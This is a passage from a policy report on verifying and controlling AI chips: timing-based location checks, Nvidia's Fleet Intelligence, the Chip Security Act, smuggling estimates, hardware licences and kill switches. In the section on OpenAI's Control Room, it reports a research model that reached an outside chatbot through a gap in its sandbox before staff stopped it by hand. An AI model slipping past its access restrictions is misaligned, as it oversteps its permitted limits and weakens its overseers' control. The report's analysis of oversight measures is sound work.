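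Timing costs little for the number of chips it can cover. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. At the upper estimate, the landmarks would cost about as much each year as inspecting one in 2,000 of the world's frontier AI chips ($12.8 million at CNAS's rates), but they could query every connected chip that had the right firmware.

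But timing works only while the chip is switched on and connected, so it cannot track a chip through a port or a warehouse. A chip that stops replying may be broken, in storage or in another country. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use timing as a continuous first check, followed by video or a visit when something looks wrong.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence software already does part of this work. The company announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Its main purpose is to help operators find overheating, faults and idle chips across large fleets, but it can also provide evidence for export audits.

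The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent collects data on temperature, power use, errors and how busy the chips are, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent is read-only, meaning it cannot change the server's settings. Its code is public, so customers can check what it collects.

For attestation, the GPU signs measurements of its firmware and configuration and sends them to the agent at the agent's request. An Nvidia service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on demand, but work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but cannot attest it. Researchers have, however, demonstrated timing checks on the H100.

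It is less clear how the tool establishes location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays. But Nvidia has not specified how it will verify location during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The method matters because the customer runs the server and the agent. A signature protects the GPU's own measurements from alteration, but a location the customer typed in would be no more reliable than the register entry it is supposed to check.

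Fleet Intelligence cannot switch off a GPU, and Nvidia says it contains no "kill switches" or backdoors, according to Converge Digest. If a chip appeared in China, Nvidia could see it there but could not use the tool to disable it. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs doubted that the software would do much against smuggling while operators could decline to install it. Nvidia has since announced that it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use the software.

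The tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the end of November 2026. Nvidia did not publish how many it has sold, so the share covered is unknown. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips, including other companies' chips, and 100,000 is about 0.5% of that total. The covered GPUs may also be the least suspicious ones, since until now their operators have chosen to be monitored.

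### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The original 2025 bill broadly defined a "chip security mechanism" as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security feature. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a more flexible version in March 2026.

In June, the Michigan representative Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding the Act to the annual defence bill. His text lets the Secretary of Commerce choose among several mechanisms and vary them by region and company:

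| Mechanism | What it involves | Whose cooperation it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| On-site checks | Periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination | Holder and host |
| Company statements | Periodic confirmation that all chips are accounted for | A US-based company or another that the Secretary considers reliable |
| Signal timing | Replies to a trusted landmark server | Manufacturer and holder |
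| Other methods | Anything that shows with "significant confidence" that no illegal diversion has occurred | Depends on the method |

The bill's "attestations" are promises by a company, not signatures from a chip. An American company that makes an attestation must also certify that it securely controls, operates, repairs and disposes of the chips. This option would suit a large American cloud company with its own data centre in Norway. A Malaysian company that rents space in someone else's building would probably face audits or timing checks.

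The text does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, physical changes to chips or any checks on chips inside the United States. It also allows a waiver if the requirements would unduly burden American competitiveness and foreign chips are plentiful. Its deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law:

| Step | Deadline | If enacted in late December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
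| Proposed rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required | One year | December 2027 |
| First review of possible improvements | Two years | December 2028 |
| Last date for requiring improvements from that review | Two years after the review | December 2030 |

The Secretary could also choose to keep a chip register for American exports, recording the location and current end user of each covered chip. To fill it, the Secretary could demand information from anyone involved in the chips' design, sale, distribution or "physical security". That last term might cover a host such as Bitdeer's subsidiary at Tydal, which will control entry to the building.

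The Act is close to becoming law. The agreement of 3 December 2026 that put the AI Overwatch Act into the defence bill also covers this Act, and Eastland reports that the bills changed little in the negotiations. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill. Congress had not yet released the final text, so details of the June version may change.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not list inspections among their tasks, and CNAS thought 500 inspections a year would take 33 staff, so exporters and private auditors would probably have to do most of the checking.

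### The dispute over feasibility

The chip industry opposed the bill on technical grounds. On 3 March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, rejected blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). It warned that rushed security features could undermine trust in American chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other industry associations asked Congress to have government and industry experts evaluate the technology before it set requirements.

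Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who co-sponsors the Act, gives a different account of Nvidia's position. He recalls that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

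The case for basic feasibility rests on more than Foster's memory. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available, and Nvidia now promotes its own tool for location audits. The industry has been divided over the Act. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six companies wrote to congressional leaders to support it, arguing that better verification would bring faster export approvals and larger sales.

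It is therefore hard to defend calling a rough timing check "infeasible", and the committee's version would also let the Secretary rely on inspections alone. A better objection is that the method is "untested". A demonstration on a few chips with willing owners does not show how well it works against a state that wants to defeat it, or how many false alarms millions of chips would produce. If ordinary faults made 0.1% of 20 million chips fail a check on a given day, someone would have to explain 20,000 cases. The June text addresses part of this problem by allowing reasonable time to investigate or repair a failed mechanism before anyone must report it.

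Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Act requires too little. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a company with enough warning could rearrange its equipment before the auditors arrived. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also notes that the 2025 bill would have required the first mechanisms within 180 days instead of a year, and argues that the record of locations and end users should be compulsory.

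The objection to predictable visits is sound, but the Secretary could fix the problem without another law. "Periodic" visits can be unannounced, so the final rule could require surprise visits on top of scheduled ones. It could also have auditors check several of a company's sites on the same day, so the company could not show them the same chips twice.

### The right place and an unknown user

Even a perfect location check confirms only part of a register entry. If an owner sells a chip without moving it, its key and address stay the same, so it still passes every location check even though the register lists the wrong owner.

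Remote users are harder still to identify. At Aolani Cloud's planned site in Malaysia, a count and a timing check would give the same results whether ByteDance or a Malaysian bank was renting the chips. Fleet Intelligence would show how busy the chips were but not who the customer was. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. A location check could reveal that chips had been shipped there, but not that Chinese customers were renting chips located elsewhere.

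Avellar and Grunewald treat where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for as separate matters to verify. For rented chips, they propose auditing how much computing capacity a cloud company has provided to each customer. An auditor would have to see the company's customer records, which are more sensitive than a chip's location, and would still have to rely on customers having given their real names.

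## Finding chips that were never registered

Inspections and timing checks start from an entry in the register, so neither can reveal a chip that has no entry. Even if every entry is accurate, the register can omit a large cluster, and it binds that cluster's owner only if someone finds the chips another way.

### Three sub-problems

Koopmanschap and Barten treat finding unregistered chips as one of three tasks that any international agreement on AI hardware has to carry out. They start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to be used to break the agreement must be under a "control regime", which in practice means in a monitored building. That minimum size is the agreement's threshold, and it will fall as algorithms improve.

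| Sub-problem | What counts as success | Effect of a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing escape from the control regime | No monitored site breaks the agreement | More sites to watch, at a higher cost |
| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | All relevant new chips go to monitored sites | Tracking still works, but secret chip factories eventually become feasible |
| Detecting hidden capacity | No site above the threshold is unknown | Search fails first |

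The first two tasks concern chips that someone already knows about. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored site is computing, they can have its power cut. If governments cannot track new chips, they can halt production at the few companies that make them. They have no similar fallback if they cannot find unregistered chips. But they would need to search for those chips only once, when the agreement began, if every later chip went straight to a monitored site.

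Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals under these headings. They found 15 kinds of measure against escape, 11 against uncontrolled acquisition and eight for detection. All eight proposals include measures against escape and uncontrolled acquisition, but two of them, Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, include none for detection. Six proposals would use satellites, and five would protect whistleblowers. None assesses how small a site its methods could find.

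Koopmanschap and Barten's verdict on the first two tasks is somewhat generous because they consider only technical feasibility, leaving out legal and commercial obstacles and the problem of how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A government can block the first task at any scale by turning inspectors away. But their ranking holds even if every government cooperates, because a cooperative government may not know about a small site on its own territory.

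### How detection fails with size

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment is the best outward sign of a data centre. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for three sizes of site. The last column assumes the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is found | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
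|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 290 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 8 years |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents is commonplace, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

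Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW and may fail below that. The figure comes from Joshua Clymer's 2025 classifier for recognising data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Because the sample had so few small sites, and none between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

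These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. A developer with a hidden site of that size could therefore cross either the European or the Californian training threshold within a month.

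Several of the eight proposals set thresholds far below what a search could enforce. A 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of chips above the equivalent of 16 H100s, a 600th of the size that satellites reliably detect. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require licences from 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 100 H100s, and Aguirre's proposal would require them from about 1,000 H100s. Owners who declare their chips could comply with any of these rules, but an authority would have little chance of finding undeclared chips.

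Spreading training over smaller sites also weakens any register that lists only facilities above a certain size. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They add that chips are closer than buildings to the activity governments want to regulate.

### What each source of evidence adds

Satellites can photograph a site without the agreement of anyone in the country. Drones and aircraft can pick out details a few centimetres across and photograph a building from the side, but they need access to the airspace. Images from either source show only the outside, so they are most useful for choosing which large sites to examine.

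Power records can expose a building that looks ordinary but draws a heavy load day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, whereas a data centre's demand is nearly flat, but so is that of smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A steady 10 MW load is therefore a reason to ask what the site is for, but it doesn't show that the site is an AI cluster. A site drawing 100 kW is one of millions of similar customers. This method also depends on utilities sharing their records, which a hostile government can forbid.

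Images and power records work better together because they depend on different signs. If each missed half of all sites of a certain size, and the misses were independent, only a quarter of the sites would escape both. An owner trying to hide a site would make the misses less independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

Sales records usually identify who owns the chips but not which building houses them. Epoch AI has traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips to a company, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has located the facilities housing only 15%, about three million chips. Its search for facilities covered only large sites. Sales records are most useful for measuring how many of a company's chips are not at its declared sites. If a company bought 50,000 chips and its declared sites hold 30,000, an authority can ask the company about the other 20,000.

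Sometimes a chip itself is evidence of a violation. The research firm TechInsights discovered that one of Huawei's Ascend chips appeared to come from TSMC. TSMC then reported the violation to American authorities, but by then millions of chips had gone to China, according to Lawfare. A complete record of TSMC's production would have included these chips, but it would not have exposed the violation unless someone had also checked where the chips were going.

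Informants can describe things that cameras and meters don't record, including who uses the chips and what for. They can also confirm or contradict claims about training runs and chip production. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and point to strong precedents. As sites get smaller, informants lose less of their usefulness than satellite images do, because even a container of servers needs someone to install and repair it. But a small site has fewer employees who might come forward.

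Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, is of limited use because most of the traffic in a training cluster passes between its own chips and never leaves the building. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can confirm a suspicion, even about an underground facility, but they have to be close to the site and so cannot be used to search a whole country. Intelligence agencies could still find sites that open research misses by combining all these sources. They might not share the findings with an international register, however, because doing so could reveal how they got them.

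### Smuggling cases

Export enforcement gives some idea of how many chips are diverted despite existing licences and criminal penalties. In March 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against three men linked to Super Micro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of these allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

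These are only charges, and the defendants are presumed innocent. The indictment refers only to a "U.S. Manufacturer". Super Micro has said the indictment does not name it, but Fortune (2026) identifies one defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, as a co-founder of the company. The $2.5 billion is the value of what the Southeast Asian company bought, and prosecutors do not allege that all of it reached China.

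Prosecutors can also charge people with attempted smuggling. Within two weeks they announced a second case, against two American citizens and a Hong Kong national. Nvidia told CRN that the three had failed its checks and received no GPUs from it. Adding up the amounts in indictments would therefore overstate the known losses, and it would also omit the cases that investigators missed.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, found much smaller quantities. It identified at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in procurement contracts from Chinese universities and research institutions. The contracts date from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, according to its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). The group also found 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, in trade data for 2023 to 2025.

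The two findings add up to about $15 million, less than a thirtieth of what prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of 2025. C4ADS counted only chips the documents mention explicitly, and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. Public records can confirm that chips are leaking and identify some of the buyers, but are a poor measure of the total.

### How many chips were smuggled

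Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure, which combines two estimates, is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

The first estimate starts from public allegations, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then increases it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted chips have been detected, which gives 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by their likely sales and allows for chips that bypass those sellers, giving 700,000.

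The detection rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based it partly on rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If the true rate were 50%, the first estimate would fall by about half. Nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations comes from the Super Micro case and from chips reportedly missing at Megaspeed. Epoch AI mentions a plea deal for only one entry, which concerns 1,776 H100s.

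Earlier estimates are of a similar size. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. From this and other evidence, it estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, later put the running total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market estimate on CNAS's method, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

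Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would fill 29 data centres of 10,000 each. These chips are hidden from American officials, but they may be running openly in China, where selling them is not illegal. An American register would have lost track of them, whereas a treaty register with China as a member could include them once Beijing declared them. The hardest chips to register are those that owners hide from their own government or with its help. Smuggling estimates do not count these separately.

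### Paying informants

The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a US Senate bill, would pay people who report export violations. An informant whose original information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the amount collected. A fine the size of Bosch's $36 million penalty would mean an award of $3.6 million to $10.8 million. The money would come from a fund supplied by the fines, according to the Congressional Record (2026).

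The informant would not have to be an American citizen, which matters because most of the relevant warehouses and data centres are abroad. Reports could be anonymous, although the Secretary of Commerce could require a name before paying. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. Federal employees acting as part of their jobs and people on certain sanctions lists would be ineligible.

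The bill also limits when compliance staff and internal auditors, who are often the first to see a false record, can receive awards. They could qualify if they reported the problem inside the company and waited 120 days, or if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation or that reporting was necessary to prevent serious financial harm. The restriction encourages companies to fix problems themselves, but chips could be moved during the 120-day wait.

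An employer who punished an informant would have to offer the job back, with double back pay and legal costs. The informant would enforce this in a US district court. This would protect an employee in California, but a technician in Johor might struggle to bring a Malaysian employer before an American judge.

The awards would also depend on someone paying a fine. The bill lists the seizure of property among the results its programme should reward, but it calculates awards only as a share of fines. An informant who led agents to 5,000 hidden chips might receive nothing if the owner was a foreign company with no money that American authorities could seize. For a chip register, the location of the chips would be the most valuable part of the tip. A fixed payment for each unregistered chip recovered would reward informants directly for that information.

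The bill also would not reward people just for reporting unregistered chips, because it covers only violations of export-control law. An American company would not break that law merely by owning an undeclared cluster in Texas. If BIS made registration a condition of export licences, as CNAS proposed in 2023, a foreign buyer's failure to register could count as a violation, and informants could then claim awards for reporting it.

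The Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act unanimously on 20 May 2026, according to the office of its sponsor, Senator Rounds. The House received it the next day, the last action listed in Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. A House committee had approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). In June Representative Kean of New Jersey offered an amendment to add the measure to the annual defence bill. But *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, November 2026) names three chip bills in the Senate's version, and this one is not among them. If the bill passes neither on its own nor as part of the defence bill before the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

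## Chips that stop working without a licence

A hardware licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip runs slowly or not at all. If an authority issued licences only for registered chips, a smuggler could still hold an unregistered chip, but it would soon slow down or stop working. This would put the burden on whoever holds the chips, whereas an authority with an ordinary register has to search for the chips missing from it.

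### Counting down an allowance

The simplest version is "offline licensing", so called because the chip does not have to be connected to the regulator. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, works out a form that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The chip then follows four steps:

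1. When it starts, or when it has used up its last allowance, it looks in its memory for a new licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the regulator signed it.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the number, so that it will not accept the same licence twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts down as it runs. At zero it halts and looks for another licence, and if it finds none it does no more computing.

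The second step links the licence to the register, because the regulator has to identify a chip before licensing it. Petrie would also let the regulator ask for the owner, location and purpose in the application. Each renewal would then update the register, and an owner who stopped reporting would lose the use of the chips.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At two billion cycles a second, close to an H100's top speed, that buys

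10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁹) = 500,000 seconds, or about 139 hours.

In those six days, 36,000 H100s at 40% of their peak would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips would need a second round of licences before reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator that preferred monthly renewals could allow about five times as many cycles per licence.

Cycles show roughly how long a chip has been running but not what it has computed. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and because the aim was only to switch chips on or off. A licence based on cycles cannot cap the size of a training run or treat a chatbot differently from a weapons simulation.

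The length of the allowance also affects how soon a chip stops working after the regulator refuses it a new licence. A chip with four spare licences in its memory could run for about a month after the regulator stopped issuing them. But owners need some spares, because in Petrie's design a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current allowance. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators ask for attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

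Licences would give a regulator power over chip holders beyond the reach of fines. A foreign cloud company that needs no more American chips might risk ignoring BIS's remote-access rule, but it could not ignore a regulator that could stop its existing chips within a week by refusing a licence. Licences would affect remote users only through the holder. At Tydal, Volta would probably apply for the licences, and a refusal would halt Anthropic's work there even if Anthropic had done nothing wrong. The regulator could be more selective by making renewal depend on Volta's customer records, but the chip would not check them.

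### A second processor to apply the rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more capable design, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. The AI chip and its memory would be sealed in an enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside and could also disable the chip permanently.

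The guarantee processor could simply verify claims, for example by signing a statement that a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. A training-run register would then contain a measurement instead of the developer's own estimate.

It could also enforce rules by blocking any operation that would take a training run past a set limit. The regulator might require a licence only for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and would grant it after an audit. Most users would never have to apply, whereas under Petrie's earlier design every chip needs a steady supply of licences.

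Petrie and colleagues would also have the guarantee processor block the chip unless it received a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. They regard this kind of expiry as the only reliable way to turn off a chip remotely. Because the owner controls which messages reach the chip, a regulator can't be sure that a stop order will arrive, but it can always withhold the next update.

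Even this design would monitor only the computation, not its purpose. A search for software flaws looks the same whether the user intends to repair or exploit them. The guarantee processor also cannot identify who ultimately benefits from a job, so a regulator would still need the cloud provider's records to find a customer's customer.

Chips already in service could get some of these features. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) divides the possible changes into hardware built into new chips, hardware added to existing chips, firmware and software. Petrie and colleagues suggest fitting existing servers with tamper-evident seals and cameras, or using a custom network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server.

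The difficulty is getting owners to accept the changes. Petrie proposes that governments compel a firmware update where they can. Elsewhere, governments could make the update a condition of favourable treatment in future export applications, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. An established cloud company would probably comply. A smuggler who expects neither a warranty nor an export licence would have no reason to, so chips already held by the least cooperative owners would stay outside the scheme until they wore out.

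### Designs and products

In 2024 Petrie thought that a manufacturer could build a firmware-only prototype in about three months and a sturdier version in six, and deploy it within a year. Judging by Nvidia's public documents, the H100 seemed to have the necessary security features already, including a check that blocks outdated firmware. It was unclear whether the chip had enough secure memory left to record used licences. Petrie expected a version with stronger hardware protection to take two to four years.

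Later surveys are more cautious. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which came out of a workshop in August 2024, lists tamper resistance, owners' privacy and the variety of chips and networks as open problems. It treats licensing as an option for less trusted users, or for a future in which the risks justify it.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A programme started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari also cites a review that found no working prototypes, and warns that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated before the mechanisms are ready.

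Part of the disagreement comes from what the chip has to measure. Ansari's rating concerns chips that measure FLOP, while Petrie's licence only requires the chip to measure time, which is much easier. A regulator could therefore have an on-off switch sooner than a way to limit individual training runs.

The extra circuitry can be small. Ansari describes another design by Petrie that spreads 10,000 small licence-checking blocks across a chip. With fewer than 40,000 transistors each, they would add at most 400 million to the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. A single guarantee processor would be easier to protect physically, but the whole scheme would depend on it, and nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters already in H100s, but Ansari considers this suitable mainly for cooperative cloud providers.

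None of the products the surveys describe disables an AI chip that lacks a regulator's licence, and the Chip Security Act would not require chips to have such a feature. Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

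### Who signs the licences

If chips needed a licence to run, their owner would still own them, but their value would depend on whoever holds the signing key. A lender that took the chips as collateral would also depend on the key holder, even if it had the right to disable them after a default, because a buyer would pay little for chips that no one would license.

If the manufacturer signed the licences, Nvidia would keep permanent control over chips it had sold. It could use that control commercially, for example to stop customers from training AI on cheaper chips meant for games. Petrie argues that such conflicts of interest are a reason for manufacturers not to make licensing decisions, though they could deliver licences that a regulator had approved. A government has wider responsibilities and may have to answer to its courts, but that would do little to reassure an owner in another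 country.

Several governments could share the decision. The chip would hold a public key for each of them and accept a licence only if enough of them had signed it. The table compares the possibilities for three states.

| Signatures needed | Who can stop the chip by refusing | Effect on the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's | The manufacturer | Depends on its supplier for as long as it uses the chip |
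| One particular state's | That state | Depends on one government |
| Any one of three states' | All three acting together | Hard to cut off, even if two states see a danger |
| Any two of three | Any two | Safe from a single hostile state |
| All three | Any one | Exposed to three separate vetoes |

Suppose the United States, Norway and Japan are the signers for a data centre in Norway, and its chips need two of the three signatures to keep running. If the United States refuses to renew the licences because of a trade dispute, Norway and Japan can still sign and keep the chips running. If Norway also refuses, because it believes the operator is training a dangerous model, the chips will stop even if Japan signs. If all three signatures were required, the United States could stop the chips by itself.

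If a licence needs *m* signatures out of *n*, then *n* − *m* + 1 refusals are enough to stop a chip. Petrie mentions a two-thirds rule as one possibility. Under that rule, six of nine regulators would have to sign, so four could block a licence.

The number of signatures required also affects reliability. Suppose each state's signing office is out of service 1% of the time, independently of the others. A licence that needs all three signatures would be unavailable about 3% of the time, compared with 0.03% for one that needs any two.

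Sharing the licence decision is not enough if one party controls the firmware, because the firmware contains the list of recognised signers. Nvidia signs its chips' firmware and is subject to American law, so other states would have reason to doubt that the list would stay the same. Petrie and colleagues would therefore also require several key states, or a large majority of members, to approve firmware updates. A state with its own chip factories, most obviously China, could still leave the agreement gradually by making chips without the mechanism, a limitation they acknowledge.

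### OpenAI's own stop system

The company that runs a model can stop it without any special hardware. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system for its research computers that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

In the system that *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes, a job's code requests an identification number from Control Room when a researcher starts the job. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks that Control Room still authorises the job, and denies all further requests after a stop order. A stop order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system briefly stores recent authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the engine denies every request.

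The stop therefore acts on the model's output, not on the chip. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the rest of a halted job may keep running, and that OpenAI has not published independent performance tests or figures on how often it has used the system.

OpenAI's Control Room and offline licensing both work by withholding permission, but a stored authorisation in Control Room lasts at most 35 seconds, while Petrie's example licence lasts 139 hours. A regulator that used 35-second licences for 36,000 chips would have to issue more than 1,000 a second, and an outage of less than a minute would stop the whole data centre. OpenAI can accept such short authorisations because it runs both the jobs and the service that authorises them.

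A fast stop also needs a prompt decision. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. A monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said there had been confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. Control Room fixes the technical failure, but its 35-second stop begins only after a person or a monitoring system gives the order.

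OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including monitoring and sandboxes that cut models off from the internet, so that no single safeguard has to work perfectly. OpenAI controls all of them. Control Room can bind a researcher or a model but not OpenAI itself, which can decide not to use it. A law could require developers to have such a system and to obey a regulator's halt orders. This would work for an American developer within reach of American courts, whether it owns or rents its chips.

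OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, has also called for kill switches in the hardware. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports a September 2025 speech in which Ho argued that software safeguards assume the hardware is secure and that someone can switch it off. Ho was worried about devious models, so a switch held by the developer would address his concern, but regulators who distrust the developer would need their own switch.

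### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia and the Chinese government have both objected publicly to kill switches. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for tracking functions in exported chips, as well as claims that Nvidia had mature technology for shutting chips down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches, because a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit.

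Nvidia has since become more willing to track chips. Besides requiring some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, it will check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Neither step lets Nvidia or the US government turn a chip off.

Reber's security argument applies better to a remote stop command than to an expiring licence, which gives an intruder no such command to send. But a fault in the licensing code or a long outage at the regulator could still halt thousands of chips at once, including some that a hospital or power company relied on. Petrie proposes independent audits and rewards for researchers who report flaws, and spare licences would keep chips running during a short outage. The remaining risk is easier to justify for a few large training clusters than for every accelerator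 in the world.

Foreign buyers worry that they would need American approval for as long as they used licensed chips. A Malaysian cloud company, for example, currently needs approval when it buys or transfers certain chips. Huawei could advertise its own chips as ones the United States can't switch off.

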